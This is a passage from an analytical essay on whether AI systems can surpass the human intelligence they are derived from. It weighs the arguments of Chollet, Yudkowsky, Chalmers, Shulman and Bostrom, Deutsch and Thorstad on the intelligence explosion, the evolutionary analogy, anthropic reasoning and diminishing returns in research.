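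As a claim about designers, the argument rests entirely on a record of failure. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a response to the essay, objects that the same reasoning would rule out ever solving any problem that is still unsolved. This objection is a little unfair, because a long run of failures is some evidence that a problem is hard. But hardly any of those billions of people tried. Counted the same way, billions of people had also failed to build an aeroplane by 1902. And anyone who did try to design a greater intelligence before the 1940s had no electronic computer to use.

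Yudkowsky also argued that differences among people are weak evidence of what minds in general can do. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for selection to refine the combination. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and a genius has much the same machinery as everyone else. If so, the small gap between an IQ of 130 and one of 170 is no guide to what different machinery could do.

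Chollet and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things when they discussed civilisation. Yudkowsky thought Chollet's argument required that no single agent can get much further on a problem than all of human civilisation has. AlphaGo Zero refutes that premise, since its play surpassed centuries of accumulated Go knowledge in three days. But the engineers who built it relied on other people's chips, software and published research, as Chollet would have expected.

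The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang defended a similar view in *The New Yorker* in 2021. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay written in reply, Chiang held that repeated self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. The historical record so far supports this view, but it does not show that a civilisation has to consist of people. Yudkowsky could not see what the word "individual" added to Chollet's argument, because a hundred programs working together towards a goal have the same effects as one program pursuing it alone. A thousand copies of a program, with shared notes and tools, would have much of what Chollet and Chiang think a lone mind lacks. But the copies would also share many mistakes, so they would gain less from their numbers than a thousand different people would.

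### From matching humans to passing them

The statistician I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the idea into steps so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He called a machine at least as intelligent as the average human AI, and one more intelligent than any human AI+. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is short:

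1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Each step is conditional on the work not being stopped, for example by a war or a ban. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

One of his arguments for the first step is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument supports the view that a system could match human intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect one to exceed it.

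To get further, Chalmers relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the way parents conceive would not make their children far more intelligent. Copying a brain into software is not extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

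The distinction explains how apes could have human descendants even though no ape could decide to have a cleverer child. Reproduction was not an extendible method for any pair of parents, but reproduction with selection produced more and more capable minds over hundreds of thousands of generations.

The last step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one before, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are.

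In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on the prospect of copying brains. He called proportionality the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would expect the explosion. Perhaps nobody knows how to train a superteacher, or perhaps a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Either problem could also affect machines that design machines.

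### Evolution is not engineering

Apes did not design humans, so the argument from human origins is about descent and has no direct bearing on whether a system can exceed its makers. Better evidence on that question comes from cases such as Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to beat him.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the inference from evolution to engineering needs an extra premise, namely that if evolution could find intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers will not find it extremely difficult. The roboticist Hans Moravec had supported the inference with an analogy to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that confidence in engineers has to come from evidence about engineers, and that if this evidence is strong enough, the argument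 from evolution is unnecessary.

Something can also exist that nobody could make on purpose. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives the example of Niagara Falls with every drop of water exactly where it was ten minutes ago. Intelligence is probably different, because making it doesn't require reproducing one exact arrangement. Crows, octopuses and people all solve problems with very different brains.

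Another objection is that our ancestors are not parts of us, so human origins do not help decide whether a committee can outdo its members. For systems composed of parts, the three-unit network is the better counterexample. A model trained on human work is closer to the case of apes and humans because it is derived from its sources. However, natural selection tested each new variant against the world, and a model that only imitates has no such test. Someone who thinks that pure imitation has a ceiling can therefore pass the chimpanzee test by pointing to this difference. She would still have to explain the chess models that outplayed the people they imitated, and her defence fails for models that also train on answers a computer can check.

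Critics can also point out that human evolution took six million years, or about 240,000 generations of 25 years each. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence inside a computer. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at up to 10²⁵. Simulating that many over a billion years of evolution, in a program that runs for one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed about 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, even the low end of the range was a century away.

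Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because evolution did not select only for intelligence. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of its selection is for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. Engineers have since built systems that learn without repeating human evolution. Language models learn from records of human work, while AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples but mastered only one game. The slowness of human evolution is therefore a poor guide to how quickly other processes can work.

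### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss a subtler objection, that the evolution of human-level intelligence on Earth may be no evidence that it evolves easily. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who is around to ask the question will find that it evolved on their own planet.

How serious this is depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and ten people wake up in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A woman wakes up and finds she is in room 7. Philosophers have proposed two rules for how she should reason about the coin.

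- **The self-sampling assumption:** she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who woke up. After heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms. After tails, only 1% are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
- **The self-indication assumption:** she should also count her own existence as evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels out the room number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

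The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be many more observers like us if it did. It favours this view almost regardless of the biological evidence, which makes many people suspicious of the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence either way, so researchers have to look for evidence that observers are not guaranteed to find.

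The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved good memories and the use of tools. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so octopus intelligence suggests that this much intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. But no other living lineage has reached the human level, so getting from there to human intelligence could still have taken great luck.

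Brandon Carter's model of hard steps limits how much luck the last stage of human evolution could have involved. Shulman and Bostrom infer from it that at most one hard step has probably occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last was completed recently, the model places the other six at random over the roughly four billion years before it, so the chance that any of them fell in the last six million years is about 0.9%.

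All this matters for the strong form of the argument, which depends on how easily intelligence like ours arises. The weak form requires only that it arose once, even by luck, because a single case shows that it is possible.

### If culture made the difference

Chollet noted that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence, and he concluded that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation. If he is right, a better artificial brain might achieve very little by itself.

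The weak form holds whichever mechanism was responsible. Creatures without cumulative culture had descendants with it, so a system still exceeded its sources. Yudkowsky also offered another explanation of the isolated children. The visual part of the brain needs light in childhood to develop properly, but this doesn't mean that the ability to see is stored in the surroundings. The brain never evolved a way to develop vision without light because every child's surroundings reliably supplied it. The brain may depend on human company for the same reason, in which case a machine could start with what children have to get from other people.

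Chalmers gave a more practical answer to critics who stressed bodies and culture, arguing that engineers can supply both. A machine can have a robot body and work among other intelligent systems. Language models already learn from far more writing than anyone could read.

The objection weakens one popular argument for the strong form. The argument is that human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains, and humans went to the Moon, so another tripling should bring an equally large leap. But most of what people can now do came from accumulated knowledge, long after their brains had reached about their present size. A machine with a larger "brain" but no better way of gathering and passing on knowledge might gain much less than the comparison with apes suggests.

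### Whether humans are already universal thinkers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that humans far surpassed apes but denies that anything could surpass humans in the same way. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood if they have enough time and memory. He compares people to computers. Once a machine is universal in Turing's sense, a bigger one can calculate faster but cannot calculate anything new. On this view, a chimpanzee could never build a rocket, while a superintelligent machine could only do sooner what human civilisation would eventually do anyway.

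Unlike most of Chollet's points, Deutsch's argument would not also have implied that nothing could exceed chimpanzees. He places apes below the threshold and humans above it, which would explain why apes could be exceeded and humans cannot.

The claim is much less secure than Turing's theorem. Turing defined exactly what his machines could do, but nobody has defined "understanding" precisely enough to prove anything similar about people. Nobody can point to a useful problem that humans could never solve with unlimited time, but people might have trouble recognising one, just as a chimpanzee doesn't know that it is missing algebra. People also differ greatly in what they manage to learn. A believer in universality has to attribute these differences to time, interest and teaching, and nobody can test that explanation by giving everyone a thousand years to learn.

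Even if Deutsch is right, universality does not set a ceiling on capacity, because capacity always depends on the time and tools allowed. A chess program that looks six moves ahead may examine 729 million sequences. A person who examined one a second, without sleeping, would need 23 years to choose a single move. Someone who read a 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis at ten minutes a page, eight hours a day, would need 14 years to finish and might not remember the beginning. If people could do everything a machine can, but much more slowly, the machine would still exceed them at any task they could not finish in the time available.

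### Possible, likely, fast and large

The weak form of the argument withstands all these objections. It shows that systems can exceed the sources they are derived from, though not that any particular machine will exceed us. The fact that a machine came from human abilities therefore does not by itself establish a human ceiling.

Whether machines are likely to surpass people depends on evidence about machines. AI Impacts notes that human brains had to run on little energy and fit through the birth canal. Machines face neither restriction, which is a reason to expect that they can exceed us. Developers also stand to make a great deal of money by building such machines. Chalmers thought that the likeliest obstacle was a decision, by people or by the machines themselves, not to continue. Machines have already surpassed people at Go and on several famous problems in mathematics. These results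 support the strong form much better than anything about apes does, but they don't establish it for every kind of work, as Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks showed.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is many times greater than ours. He argues that such claims need strong evidence because fast growth often slows down. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

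Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but for fewer than one in the 2000s. The research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, speeding up everything else can make the program at most ten times faster. Shortages of energy and materials would slow growth further.

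Thorstad finds Chalmers's case for proportionality thin. Chalmers observed that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not invent a computer.

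Human evolution provides some evidence on the other side. Yudkowsky argues that brains would not have kept growing over the last few million years, despite their drawbacks, unless each addition was worth more than the last. But the drawbacks of a large brain may have shrunk as our ancestors found better food. Thorstad could also reply that here, too, the gains might level off later.

Another of Thorstad's points is weaker than it looks. He cites a finding that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Under the usual formula, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that whether intelligence "explodes" can depend on the scale used to measure it.

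More capable machines can do more research, so harder problems alone do not determine whether progress slows. If each doubling of a machine's capability doubles the research it can do in a month, and the first doubling takes a year, then how long later doublings take depends on how quickly the problems get harder.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time taken by the first five doublings |
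| --- | --- |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 7, 5 and 4 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months each |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 41 and 61 months |

Only the first row shows an explosion, which could last only until it hit a bottleneck or a physical limit. In the third row, ideas get harder to find faster than the machines improve, as Thorstad expects, so progress slows with every step, but capability still grows 32-fold in about 13 years. The history of apes and humans cannot show which row is right, but in all three, a machine that began at the level of the best human would surpass that level.
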